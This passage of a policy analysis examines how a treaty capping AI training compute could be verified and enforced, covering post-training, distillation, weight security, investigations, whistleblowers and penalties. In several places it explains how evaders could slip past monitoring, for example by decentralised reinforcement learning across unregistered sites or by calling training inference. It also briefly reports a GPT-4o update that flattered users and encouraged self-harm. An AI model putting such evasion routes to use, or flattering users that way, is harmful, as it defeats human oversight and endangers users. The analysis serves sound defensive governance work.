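Post-training has also produced much of the recent progress at the frontier. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes 18 months of gains in OpenAI's best models entirely to post-training on the same base model, GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and Epoch AI considers it quite possible that one of those models, o3, started from the newer GPT-4.1. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance,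 then improved two to three times as fast as other models. These gains may not all come from post-training, however, because several things changed within the same few months, including how much compute models used to answer each question.

The table compares some post-training runs with the draft's limit. The times use the draft's assumption that chips reach half their top 8-bit speed.

| Training | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with the 10²³ limit | Time on 16 H100s |
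|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.004% | Under 5 minutes |
| Reasoning stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10²⁰ | Under 0.1% | Under 2 hours |
| Reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10²³ | About equal | 73 days |
| Reasoning stage of DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10²³ | 6 times | 1.2 years |

The figure for Nvidia's model comes from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, and those for Microsoft's and DeepSeek's models come from The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. The DeepSeek-R1 figure is uncertain. It is about 20% of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from, but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives only 3.75% for R1-Zero, a related model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement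 learning. That share would be about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the draft's limit.

Reinforcement learning would take an evader much longer than the table suggests, because chips spend most of the time generating answers, which they do less efficiently than ordinary training. Epoch AI assumes they run at 5 to 20% of their top speed. At those speeds, 16 H100s would need between six months and two years to perform 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia's run took 140,000 H100-hours, which would take 16 chips a year. Together, the draft's limits on hardware and post-training therefore hinder reinforcement learning more than the figure of 73 days implies.

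How much could the evader gain by stopping at the limit? *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes progress on a fixed model and set of problems with an S-shaped curve:

share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (*M* ÷ *C*)ᴮ)

Here *C* is the compute spent so far, *M* is the compute at which the model reaches half its maximum gain, and *B* controls how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1 for simplicity, a run that stopped at 10²³ FLOP would deliver one-seventh of the possible gain if *M* were 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and half if *M* were 10²³. Inspectors would need to measure *M* for the best public models before they could say how much protection the limit gives. Companies have found it worthwhile to keep increasing reinforcement learning compute, which rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, so the gains evidently hadn't run out at o1's scale.

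What an evader can achieve by retraining also depends on the starting model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best performance models reach after post-training rises consistently with the compute used to train them. An evader would therefore start from the strongest model available, and each stronger model that becomes public increases what they could achieve with 10²³ FLOP. Better methods would also increase it, and Scher and colleagues single out innovations that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference as a major risk to their treaty.

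### Reinforcement learning across many sites

An evader who couldn't wait a year could spread the work over several unregistered sites. This is easier than decentralised pre-training because most of the sites only have to run the model:

1. A central site sends each of the others a copy of the current model.
2. Each site has its copy attempt a set of problems many times, and checks the results automatically.
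3. The sites send the attempts and their scores back as text.
4. The central site adjusts the weights so that successful attempts become more likely, and sends out the new version.

The text takes up very little space. Sending a new copy of a 70-billion-weight model at 100 megabits per second would take about three hours, but the sites can keep using a slightly outdated copy in the meantime. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, consider post-training particularly well suited to this kind of network.

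The best-known example of decentralised reinforcement learning is INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model from Prime Intellect, the company that pre-trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet. In later tests by other researchers, INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it had started from. Kryś and colleagues say it is unclear whether the decentralised method was to blame or whether the tests had exposed problems with reinforcement learning more generally. INTELLECT-2 shows that a network can carry out this kind of training, but not that the training produces a better model. Since the same basic procedure works well inside data centres, it would be unwise to count on decentralised training continuing to give poor results.

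Most of the computing in such a network is inference. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per weight, and training on it takes about 6. If the central site trains on one attempt in eight, the share of operations spent on generating attempts is:

(8 × 2) ÷ (8 × 2 + 6) ≈ 73%

Generation takes an even larger share of chip time, because it uses the chips less efficiently. Most of the sites never update the model's weights, so an inspector would find a finished model answering questions, which the treaty allows. Link limits may not help either, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test them on reinforcement learning.

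The questions used for retraining would look unusual, because few customers ask for hundreds of solutions to the same problem and have a program score each one. A network tap that recorded questions and answers could detect this pattern at a declared site, but an unregistered site would have no tap.

The treaty should also say how to count the compute. The draft's definition of training includes reinforcement learning, and presumably this covers both the attempts and the adjustments, but an operator could claim that the attempts were ordinary inference. An inspector who accepted this claim would count only 27% of the operations in the example, so a run of 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP would appear to be within the limit.

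### Learning from another model's answers

Developers can avoid much of the compute that reinforcement learning requires by training a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. This is partly why Phi-4-reasoning's reasoning stage needed so little compute. According to The Decoder, both it and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra relied heavily on other models' outputs, so the compute figures for these two models leave out most of the work that produced their abilities.

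Training a 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens of worked answers, a large collection, would take 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 4% of the draft's monitoring level, and 16 H100s could do it in about seven and a half hours. No plausible limit on post-training could prevent this without also banning much ordinary fine-tuning.

Distillation also doesn't require the better model's weights. Anyone who can ask a model enough questions can collect its answers, so locking the weights in a secure building isn't enough to prevent it. The company that runs the model could limit how many answers each customer receives, look for groups of accounts that ask similar questions in bulk, and show only a summary of the model's reasoning. It can't do any of this for an open-weight model running on someone else's chips.

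The main limitation for an evader is that distillation works best for catching up to a more capable model. Going well beyond that model would take another method, such as reinforcement learning. Under a halt, the most capable existing model that people can use would therefore set a rough ceiling on what distillation could achieve. That ceiling would rise with every new model if the treaty only slowed development.

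### Securing the weights

Ensuring that weights never leave supervised facilities would prevent both kinds of retraining. The MIRI draft restricts what inspectors may take from a training site, but no article requires developers to secure their weights or forbids them from publishing them. A company could train a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP under full supervision, then immediately post it online.

The private models that companies already have when the treaty begins pose a greater risk than that example. A new model trained below the draft's cap would probably be no better than DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which are already public and took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, unless training methods had improved a lot. But a thief who copied the weights from one of the largest training runs would immediately gain what 16 H100s would take a thousand years to compute, and could then improve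 the model with a few weeks of post-training. Theft of these private models seems to be the draft's most serious omission, and it would be fairly easy to address.

The treaty could require developers to store the weights of their strongest models only at declared sites, and inspectors could limit how fast data leaves. At 1 megabyte per second, copying out a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take 23 days. A busy site would need a higher limit to send customers their answers, and a thief could use some of that capacity. But the limit would still make a theft take hours or days instead of minutes, giving guards more time to notice.

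These measures work much better against hackers and dishonest employees than against the state hosting the site, which controls the building and can order the company to hand over a copy of the weights. Foreign inspectors could monitor and seal the storage machines, but they would face the same problems as with any other equipment on a hostile state's territory. A state that secretly copied the weights would still need chips to retrain them.

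Some methods would let people use a model without having all of it. Casper and colleagues describe three:

- The developer can keep some of the model's layers on its own servers and release the rest. This makes the model slower, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small.
- The developer can lock a model to particular chips, so that it won't run on others. This requires specialised, secure hardware that many users don't have.
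- The developer can release the weights in encrypted form and use a kind of encryption that allows calculations without decrypting them. Existing versions can handle models with tens of millions of weights, around a thousand times too small.

Casper and colleagues regard these mainly as possible steps towards a full release. For a treaty, the lock seems most useful in the long run, because the same secure chips could also include verification features. None of the three is ready to protect a large model yet.

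### Checking which model is running

At a declared site, inspectors can compare a hash of a model's weights with the hash of the approved version to check whether the operator has changed the model. It is harder to make sure that the chips are using the file that was checked. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes combining limits on bandwidth with frequent wipes of the chips' memory. A wipe would erase any partly trained model that the operator hadn't managed to save elsewhere, and inspectors could then watch the approved weights being reloaded. The paper warns that such measures might fail if AI systems could quickly invent new training methods.

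Investigators who find a model outside declared sites may want to know where it came from. Statistical tests can show whether two models were trained independently, and researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone. These methods could link a secretly retrained model to the public one it started from. They wouldn't alone show how much computation the retraining used, so proving a breach of the 10²³ FLOP limit would require other evidence, such as records from the chips.

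Developers can also hide a marker in a model so that others can recognise the model later. Some markers depend on the software that runs the model, and users can switch them off. Markers in the weights are harder to remove, but those strong enough to survive retraining tend to be easier to notice.

Monitoring how a model is used is harder than checking which model it is. AI companies already look for customers who seem to be working on biological weapons. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how thorough this monitoring is, or whether it would remain reliable as models improved.

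A user can also get more out of an old model without changing its weights, for example by phrasing questions better. The draft doesn't count this as training, but it lets the inspecting body keep testing models and tighten the limits if the results are worrying.

Inference monitoring can't reach private computers, but limited hardware restricts what their owners can do. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, needs the memory of two H100s, so 16 H100s could hold only eight copies. Anyone who wanted thousands of copies to work together on a problem would need a cluster large enough to require registration. Kryś and colleagues similarly argue that releasing a model's weights doesn't give everyone the means to run it at scale, because this takes specialised chips that are mostly in large data centres. They add that developers are working on ways to run models across networks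 of volunteers, which could weaken this protection.

### Whether developers should be free to publish weights

A developer can withdraw a private model, but not one that it has published. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, a published model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Removing a model from the main websites makes it harder to find but leaves every existing copy usable. People have already created thousands of versions of public models by retraining them specifically to remove the safeguards.

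A treaty can only affect what developers publish from now on, and there are good arguments for letting them keep releasing open models. Outside researchers can examine an open model in ways that a company wouldn't normally allow, and the release of DeepSeek-R1 enabled independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. People can adapt open models to their own languages and needs without asking a company's permission. Openness also spreads power, which matters more if a treaty puts the strongest AI systems under the supervision of a few governments.

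Supporters also argue that regulators should judge each release by how much danger it adds to what people can already do. By that standard, a blanket ban on publishing new models would be hard to justify under the MIRI draft, because a model trained below the cap adds little risk if stronger models are already public. The inspecting body could test each new model and allow its release if better methods had not made it unusually capable.

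The same test supports a ban on releasing models far more capable than any public model. Their weights would give every evader a far better starting point, and nobody could undo the release if the models proved more dangerous than expected. Researchers could instead study such models at supervised sites, with enough access to examine the weights and try modifications. Outsiders would lose some freedom, since they would again need permission, which governments might refuse to critics. That loss still seems acceptable for a treaty meant to prevent more capable models from spreading before anyone knows how to control them.

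A ban on releasing model weights would have to cover every country with a leading developer. Estimates cited by Casper and colleagues put the best open-weight models only 6 to 12 months behind the best private ones, and many of the leading open models are Chinese. If only American companies had to keep their weights private, evaders would use Chinese models. MIRI's list of preparatory steps includes American and Chinese work on standards for open-weight models, but only for risks such as biological weapons, and its draft treaty doesn't develop the idea further.

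## Investigating a suspected violation

Chip registers, meters, audits and tests of models will all produce warning signs, most of which will have innocent causes, such as a broken monitor, a mistyped serial number or a job that a company forgot to declare. Inspectors have to identify the real violations quickly enough for other governments to respond, and with enough evidence to convince them.

### From an anomaly to a finding

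The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) went through the whole process in North Korea. In 1992 the country let inspectors into its Yongbyon nuclear site and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped dust from the equipment and analysed it. Plutonium slowly turns into americium, so the ratio of the two shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years.

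The IAEA asked North Korea for an explanation and didn't get a convincing one. The United States then supplied satellite photographs of two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency demanded to see both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

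The inspectors had detected the deception, but they couldn't establish how much plutonium North Korea had. The board could still reach a finding because the agency couldn't verify the declaration and North Korea had refused access.

The investigation took about eleven months. The MIRI draft sets much shorter deadlines for similar steps:

1. A state with a concern notifies the suspected state, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days.
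2. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the treaty's governing council can have the inspecting body collect documents and hold closed technical meetings.
3. The council can order a challenge inspection, and the host state must open the site within 24 hours.
4. The council decides whether there was a violation and what should follow.

Even if the council acted instantly, six days could pass between the complaint and the visit. In that time, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s running at half their top 8-bit speed could perform 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the draft's cap. That is still only 1% of the compute used in the largest existing runs. A state that already has strong evidence can save time by requesting an inspection immediately.

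### Telling a violation from a mistake

For large sites, the draft simplifies the inspectors' task, because an unregistered covered cluster is a violation whatever its chips are doing.

An army may keep the purpose of its data centre confidential, but it has to declare the chips. Scher and colleagues expect that some armies and intelligence agencies won't want any monitoring, and the draft treaty allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites. If inspectors find undeclared chips on a military base, the host government may say they are for codebreaking. That may be true, and it would make the discovery less alarming, but failing to declare the chips would still violate the treaty.

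Small sites are harder to judge. Inspectors would need evidence linking a site to others, such as copies of the same partly trained model at two addresses, to prove that it belongs to a decentralised network. Rahman warns that proving this may not be possible.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent cause | Evidence of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor stops reporting | The device broke | The power meter shows that the chips kept running |
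| Heavy traffic between groups of chips | The operator was loading a model | The bursts recur at regular intervals for weeks |
| A warehouse uses a lot of electricity | Cryptocurrency mining | AI chips that are missing from the register |
| Unexplained hours in a company's log | Poor record-keeping | A saved model that no declared job produced |

Statistics can help inspectors judge whether device failures are suspicious. If a site normally loses two monitors a week to random faults, it should lose ten or more that way in only about one week in 20,000. But a faulty software update could disable hundreds at once, so inspectors would need to examine the devices before accusing anyone.

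Signs of concealment are the best evidence that a violation was deliberate. A researcher who exceeds the 10²² FLOP approval level through a miscalculation will probably have ordinary records of the run, while a deliberate violator may keep two sets of logs or buy chips through a shell company. The draft treaty presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. Investigators therefore don't have to prove intent, but a careless laboratory is treated the same as a deliberate violator. The suspect should at least have a chance to rebut the presumption.

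### Sharing intelligence

Under the draft, the United States and China each run their own investigations using satellites, intercepted communications and other sources. States may not interfere with one another's satellites or deliberately hide activities from them, a rule also found in several nuclear treaties. Governments and individuals can also send information to a special division of the inspecting body, which combines it with inspection reports and the chip register.

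Intelligence agencies share information reluctantly, because a detailed tip can reveal who supplied it. Scher and colleagues recognise this and require the division to protect confidential material. But another clause of their draft requires the inspecting body to give the United States and China all compliance-relevant information it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, this clause would require the body to pass an American tip about a secret Chinese site to China.

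The clause is meant to assure both powers that nobody is keeping evidence from them, but it needs an exception for information about the state under investigation, at least until inspectors reach the site. Otherwise, agencies will share only what they can safely reveal, such as satellite photographs, and withhold reports from human sources.

### Whistleblowers

Congress created the best-known whistleblower programme in 2010 at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). People whose information leads to a large penalty receive 10 to 30% of the money collected, and the law forbids their employers to retaliate. The largest award, in 2023, was nearly $279 million. Rahman notes that the programme has recovered billions of dollars and suggests a similar one for reporting unauthorised training runs.

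The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would apply this model to chip smuggling. It offers the same share of any fine collected, and foreigners can qualify. Informants can report anonymously through a lawyer, but the Commerce Department may ask who they are before it pays. An employee whose company punishes them for reporting can sue for their job back and twice the pay they lost.

A House committee approved a matching bill in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its version unanimously in May and sent it to the House, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. The House had apparently not voted on it by early December.

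The bill would need changes to work for a training treaty. It gives officials up to 60 days to decide whether a report is credible, but a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could break the draft's cap in 12 days. It also generally denies awards to compliance staff and internal auditors, who are among the people most likely to notice a false computing log. They can qualify in some cases, for example if they reported the problem internally and then waited 120 days. Because the awards come from fines, an informant would get nothing for exposing a government project that never paid a fine. A treaty could instead offer fixed rewards from a common fund.

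The MIRI draft offers informants no rewards. Scher and colleagues considered rewards but worry that states would see them as paying citizens to betray their country. The draft concentrates on protecting employees, officials, suppliers and relatives who might suffer for a disclosure. It cancels confidentiality agreements that would prevent reporting, and it requires states to offer informants and their families asylum and safe travel. The asylum provision has precedents in American law. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists.

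People who took part in a violation also need a safe harbour, a promise that they won't be prosecuted if they report it in time. The draft forbids criminal action against someone for making a report, but it isn't clear whether this protection covers the informant's own part in the violation. It should cover that too, because an engineer who has spent three months on a forbidden run may otherwise decide it is safer not to report it.

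The number of people involved matters a great deal. Suppose that two people at each of the 34 sites in Rahman's simulated network know about the run, and that each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 50%

If fear of prison reduces each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, the chance that at least one person reports falls to about 7%. This deterrent effect is the main weakness of whistleblower programmes in closed states. The government may monitor reporting channels, control who can leave the country and punish relatives who stay behind. Asylum helps only people who manage to leave. The draft makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation, but the council would have to agree that the mistreatment had happened, and China and the United States both sit on the council.

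Open states have a similar problem with classified work. An American who told Chinese inspectors about a secret military project would risk a long prison sentence unless Congress changed the law first.

### Challenge inspections and the veto

New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 visits a year. Rahman cites it as a precedent for short-notice visits and gives this maximum as the yearly figure for 2011 to 2022. However, the visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia formally refused access in August 2022.

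Under New START, each side could inspect the other's bases without citing a suspicion or winning a vote. Inspectors could choose a base at short notice, pick a missile and count its warheads. But they could visit only declared sites, so the visits couldn't directly uncover a secret base.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The host can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, and may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers.

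In the convention's first 25 years, no state demanded such an inspection. One likely reason is that a visit that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and may expose its sources. States have usually preferred to raise their doubts in private.

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the convention but reverse its voting rule. Their council starts with two members, the United States and China, and must approve every challenge inspection by consensus. The articles on the council, inspections and disputes don't require a member to step aside when it is the suspect. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of itself or an ally, and block a finding that it had broken the treaty.

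This is a serious flaw, because these two countries are the most able to carry out a large secret run. A veto would look suspicious, but it would leave other governments without the evidence an inspection might have produced. The draft also lets a state take military action as a last resort without the council's prior approval. A country with a worrying tip could therefore find it legally easier to attack a site than to inspect it.

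Copying the convention's rule wouldn't work while the council has only two members, since excluding the accused would leave the accuser to decide alone. It would be better to give each country a fixed number of visits that need nobody's approval, as New START does, but to allow those visits at undeclared sites too. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, which would keep a rival from using endless visits to spy or disrupt work.

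The draft also requires the inspected state to approve the inspectors. This is common in arms control and need not cause delay if both sides agree on a list of names in advance.

An operator given 24 hours' notice of an inspection can wipe drives or send a partly trained model elsewhere within hours, but removing a thousand chips without being seen is much harder. The draft allows officials to watch the site during the notice period and to search people and vehicles that leave. Challenge inspections should therefore be better at proving that a site has undeclared chips than at showing what the chips were used for.

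### The chance of detection over time

The longer a forbidden run lasts, the more chances inspectors have to find it. As an illustration, suppose that they have a 5% chance of detecting it each month. Their chances over six months and two years are:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

An evader might try to reduce the risk of detection by finishing sooner. To do the same amount of computing in six months instead of two years, a decentralised network would need at least four times as many sites, or 136 instead of 34. If each site is equally likely to expose the network, the monthly chance of detection rises from 5% to 18.5%, and the total over six months is 71%, the same as for 34 sites over two years. The evader must also buy four times as many chips, which creates more purchase records for inspectors to find.

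Quadrupling the number of chips at a single hidden site doesn't make the building four times as conspicuous. About 200 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, and 800 could do it in six months. Even if the larger site doubled the monthly chance of detection from 5% to 10%, the total chance would be 47% over six months, compared with 71% for the smaller site over two years. An evader who can hide one medium-sized site is therefore less likely to be caught if it uses more chips and finishes sooner, up to the size at which the cooling equipment would show up in satellite images.

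A short run also gives inspectors less time to act on what they detect. If they notice the first sign in month five and need three months to investigate, a six-month run will finish before they reach a finding.

### Combining several methods

Inspectors would use several methods at once. Suppose that over the whole of a secret project, purchase records have a 40% chance of exposing it, whistleblowers 30%, foreign spies 30% and satellites 20%. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

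1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 76%

But a state could defeat all four methods with one well-planned deception. It could put the chips on a military base with its own power station, buy them through the defence budget, staff the site with soldiers, and run a real military project there to explain the activity. If this deception has a 50% chance of defeating them all, the chance of detection falls by half, to 38%.

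Adding more methods with the same weakness helps very little. A fifth method with a 50% chance of success would raise the total chance only to 44% if the same deception also defeated it, whereas one with a 30% chance would raise it to 57% if the deception didn't affect it. Inspectors should therefore ask what each new method depends on as well as how accurate it is. Whistleblowers and staff interviews, for example, both fail if the state can frighten its employees.

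Inspectors can learn much more if the suspected state cooperates. Harack and colleagues argue that satellites and spying can show broadly what another state is doing, such as investing in chips and power, but provide little reliable detail about what its computers are doing. A state must therefore help prove its own compliance with rules about computing.

They assess whether such proof is possible under four assumptions that make verification difficult:

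- Decentralised training works with very little loss of efficiency, so small data centres need monitoring too.
- Training methods may improve rapidly.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may need to regulate even that secret work in detail.

The assumption about decentralised training is harsher than Rahman's results, in which large networks waste most of their computing.

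| Type of agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating weapons that use AI | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

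Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many agreements on AI without speculative technology. For rules on data-centre computing, such as those in a training treaty, they would combine their proposed jointly inspected data centre with simple verification devices at other sites. None of the four assumptions would prevent this. Hidden sites would have no such devices, so the inspecting body would still need chip records, intelligence and informants to find them.

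### False accusations and standards of proof

A single alarm is weak evidence when violations are rare. Suppose that one suspicious site in 100 really hosts a forbidden run, and that a test detects 90% of such runs but also wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. Among 10,000 suspicious sites, the test would flag 90 guilty ones and 495 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged site is guilty is:

90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

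If a second, independent test of the same quality also flags the site, the chance of a violation rises to 77%, and a third such result raises it to 98%. But if all three tests rely on the same faulty sensor, the chance stays at 15%.

False reports can also come from people. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who received asylum in Germany, claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States used this claim in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. Investigators found no such laboratories, and in 2011 the man admitted he had made the story up. Rewards and asylum encourage true reports but also give people a reason to make false ones, so inspectors need to check an informant's account against independent evidence. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* requires informants to submit their information under penalty of perjury to receive an award, and lets officials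 bar people who repeatedly file reports that aren't credible.

A state might knowingly make a false accusation to get inspectors into a rival's laboratory or to justify sanctions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that abuses challenge inspections may have to pay for them. An AI treaty could copy this rule, but the penalty should apply only to accusations made in bad faith, because states that feared having to pay for honest mistakes might not report real violations.

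How certain should a state be before it acts? One simple rule is to act when the probability of a violation exceeds:

*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Here *F* is the harm from acting against an innocent state, and *M* is the harm from failing to act against a guilty one. If a missed violation is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary inspection, a 10% probability of a violation justifies an inspection. If punishing an innocent state is nine times as harmful as missing a violation, governments should be 90% sure of a state's guilt before they punish it.

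States won't agree on how to weigh the harm of a missed violation against the risk of a conflict, so two governments could accept the same facts and still disagree about whether to act. A government that shares MIRI's view of superintelligence would consider a missed violation catastrophic and might act on thin evidence, while one that sees AI mainly as an economic advantage would want near certainty before it risked a conflict.

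The draft requires "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for military action, but defines neither phrase. It also requires military action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, but doesn't specify how sure a government must be that a violation is taking place. The parties should require stronger evidence for more harmful responses. One unexplained anomaly could justify a request for an explanation, and two independent signs could justify an inspection. Penalties should require physical evidence, a refusal of access or several sources that the same mistake couldn't have affected.

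The parties also need someone to apply these standards. A council that requires American and Chinese agreement will probably reach no finding in the most serious cases, and each government will then rely on its own intelligence. A panel of technical experts from other countries could examine the evidence and publish its conclusion without either government's approval. The panel couldn't force anyone to act, but governments deciding whether to support sanctions would have better evidence than the accuser's word.

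## Responding to a violation

A student who lends a graphics card to an illegal training network has much less to lose than a company that hides a training run from its auditors or a government that expels inspectors. They also answer to different authorities. Treaties bind states, so under the MIRI draft, national courts punish people and companies, and the treaty's own penalties apply to governments.

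### Individuals and companies

The draft would require each state to punish banned research in proportion to the offence and severely enough to deter it, but does not specify fines or prison terms. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

Few members of an open network would deserve severe punishment, because someone who lends a gaming card may not know how large the training run is. A warning would probably stop most of them, and police could confiscate the machines of those who carried on. Prison makes more sense for organisers who knew what they were running and kept recruiting. Courts could also order websites to take down the software.

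Some organisers would leave for a country outside the treaty. MIRI wants researchers who do this to know they still risk arrest. The new country would probably refuse to extradite them, so the threat would mainly limit where they could travel. MIRI would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

Companies can weigh a fine against the profit from cheating. If a company expects to gain *G* and has a probability *p* of getting caught, a fine *F* deters it only if:

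*F* > *G* ÷ *p*

To deter a company that would gain $2 billion from a violation and has a 25% chance of getting caught, a fine has to exceed $8 billion. Under the EU AI Act, the largest fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $100 billion would pay at most $3 billion.

Confiscating a company's chips would hurt it more than most fines, and would also stop the violation. A milder penalty would withdraw its licence to train models but let it keep serving customers. In either case, the company should have to delete the forbidden model so that it doesn't benefit from the violation. The US Federal Trade Commission set some precedent for this in 2021, when it made the company behind the photo app Ever delete face-recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. But regulators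 can't easily confirm that a company has deleted every copy.

Criminal liability matters because managers may treat even a large fine as a cost of doing business. Volkswagen's diesel fraud cost the company more than €30 billion, and an American court also sentenced one of its managers to seven years in prison. American prosecutors charged other executives too, but they stayed in Germany, which doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. A treaty would need to require each state to prosecute its own executives or hand them over.

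If a company violates the treaty and its government acts promptly against it, other states can leave the matter to that government's courts. If the government hides the evidence or lets the company keep the model, other states should treat the violation as the government's own.

### What the draft allows against states

When the council finds that a state has broken the rules, Article XI of the draft treaty lets it demand extra monitoring, restrict the state's AI work or order the state to give up AI hardware. The council can also call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

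Article XII lets states respond to a violation with cyberattacks that sabotage AI development, seizure of chips, and military attacks that disable or destroy AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

A state that takes protective action must publicly explain its purpose, name the targets and say what would end the action. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government, and it must limit harm to civilians where practical. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, or once the other side has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips. The other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression. The council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate.

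Most treaties leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues prefer to state it because they consider deterrence central to the agreement, and because written limits may prevent abuse. They base their treaty article on force on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. That legal basis is weak, since the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and many international lawyers doubt that it allows a strike on a threat that isn't imminent. Members could at least agree to the rule among themselves, but a country outside the treaty would not have agreed to it.

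The treaty has no end date. Under Article XV, a state may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it has to hand over or disable all its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. Other states may still take protective action against it after it leaves.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that members be able to withdraw with only four months' notice. Finke considers a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such build so far took about four months, so members who gave notice at once could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke also argues that states are more willing to sign an agreement they can leave, and less likely to cheat on it.

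The draft's notice period guards against a member leaving to build superintelligence, while Finke's reflects a worry that members who stay in will be overtaken. A state that feared being overtaken would find the draft's version of withdrawal useless, because it would have to give up its chips just when it wanted to use them. It would probably break the treaty openly instead.

### Countries outside the treaty

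MIRI argues that a coalition led by the United States and China could enforce a halt even if many countries never joined. The coalition would refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. Because it would check how its own data centres were used, it could also stop outsiders from secretly training models on rented chips. It would bar its citizens and companies from funding or equipping banned research, or teaching others to do it, in any country. The chips outsiders already had would gradually wear out.

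The plan should work against a country with few chips. At 40% of their top 8-bit speed, 1,000 H100s would need about 20 years to match the largest existing training runs. But a country that already had 100,000 could do it in 73 days, before an embargo had any noticeable effect. MIRI therefore considers it vital that every country with a very large number of chips joins the treaty, under pressure from sanctions if necessary.

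An embargo is also much weaker against a country that makes its own chips. MIRI says it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to produce the best AI hardware, but this assumes that the coalition includes China. If China stayed out or later left, the others could deny it foreign memory, spare parts and chipmaking machines. That would hurt production, because Huawei's output in 2025 relied partly on stockpiled foreign components, but it wouldn't stop it. China would also have a strong reason to replace what it could no longer buy. Control of the supply chain could therefore enforce the treaty against nearly every country except the United States and China, which are the most able to break it.

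Countries outside the treaty would create problems for members even without chips of their own. Members would have to pay for intelligence on them, and a member could secretly move forbidden research to their territory. Researchers might move there too. MIRI proposes making it expensive to stay outside, for example by banning imports of AI services from these countries.

### How quickly a state could break out

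In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb once it stopped respecting limits on its nuclear program. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal aimed to raise Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year, to give other countries time to respond.

For a state that openly quits a treaty on training compute, the calculation is:

breakout time = time to get the chips running + training compute ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip)

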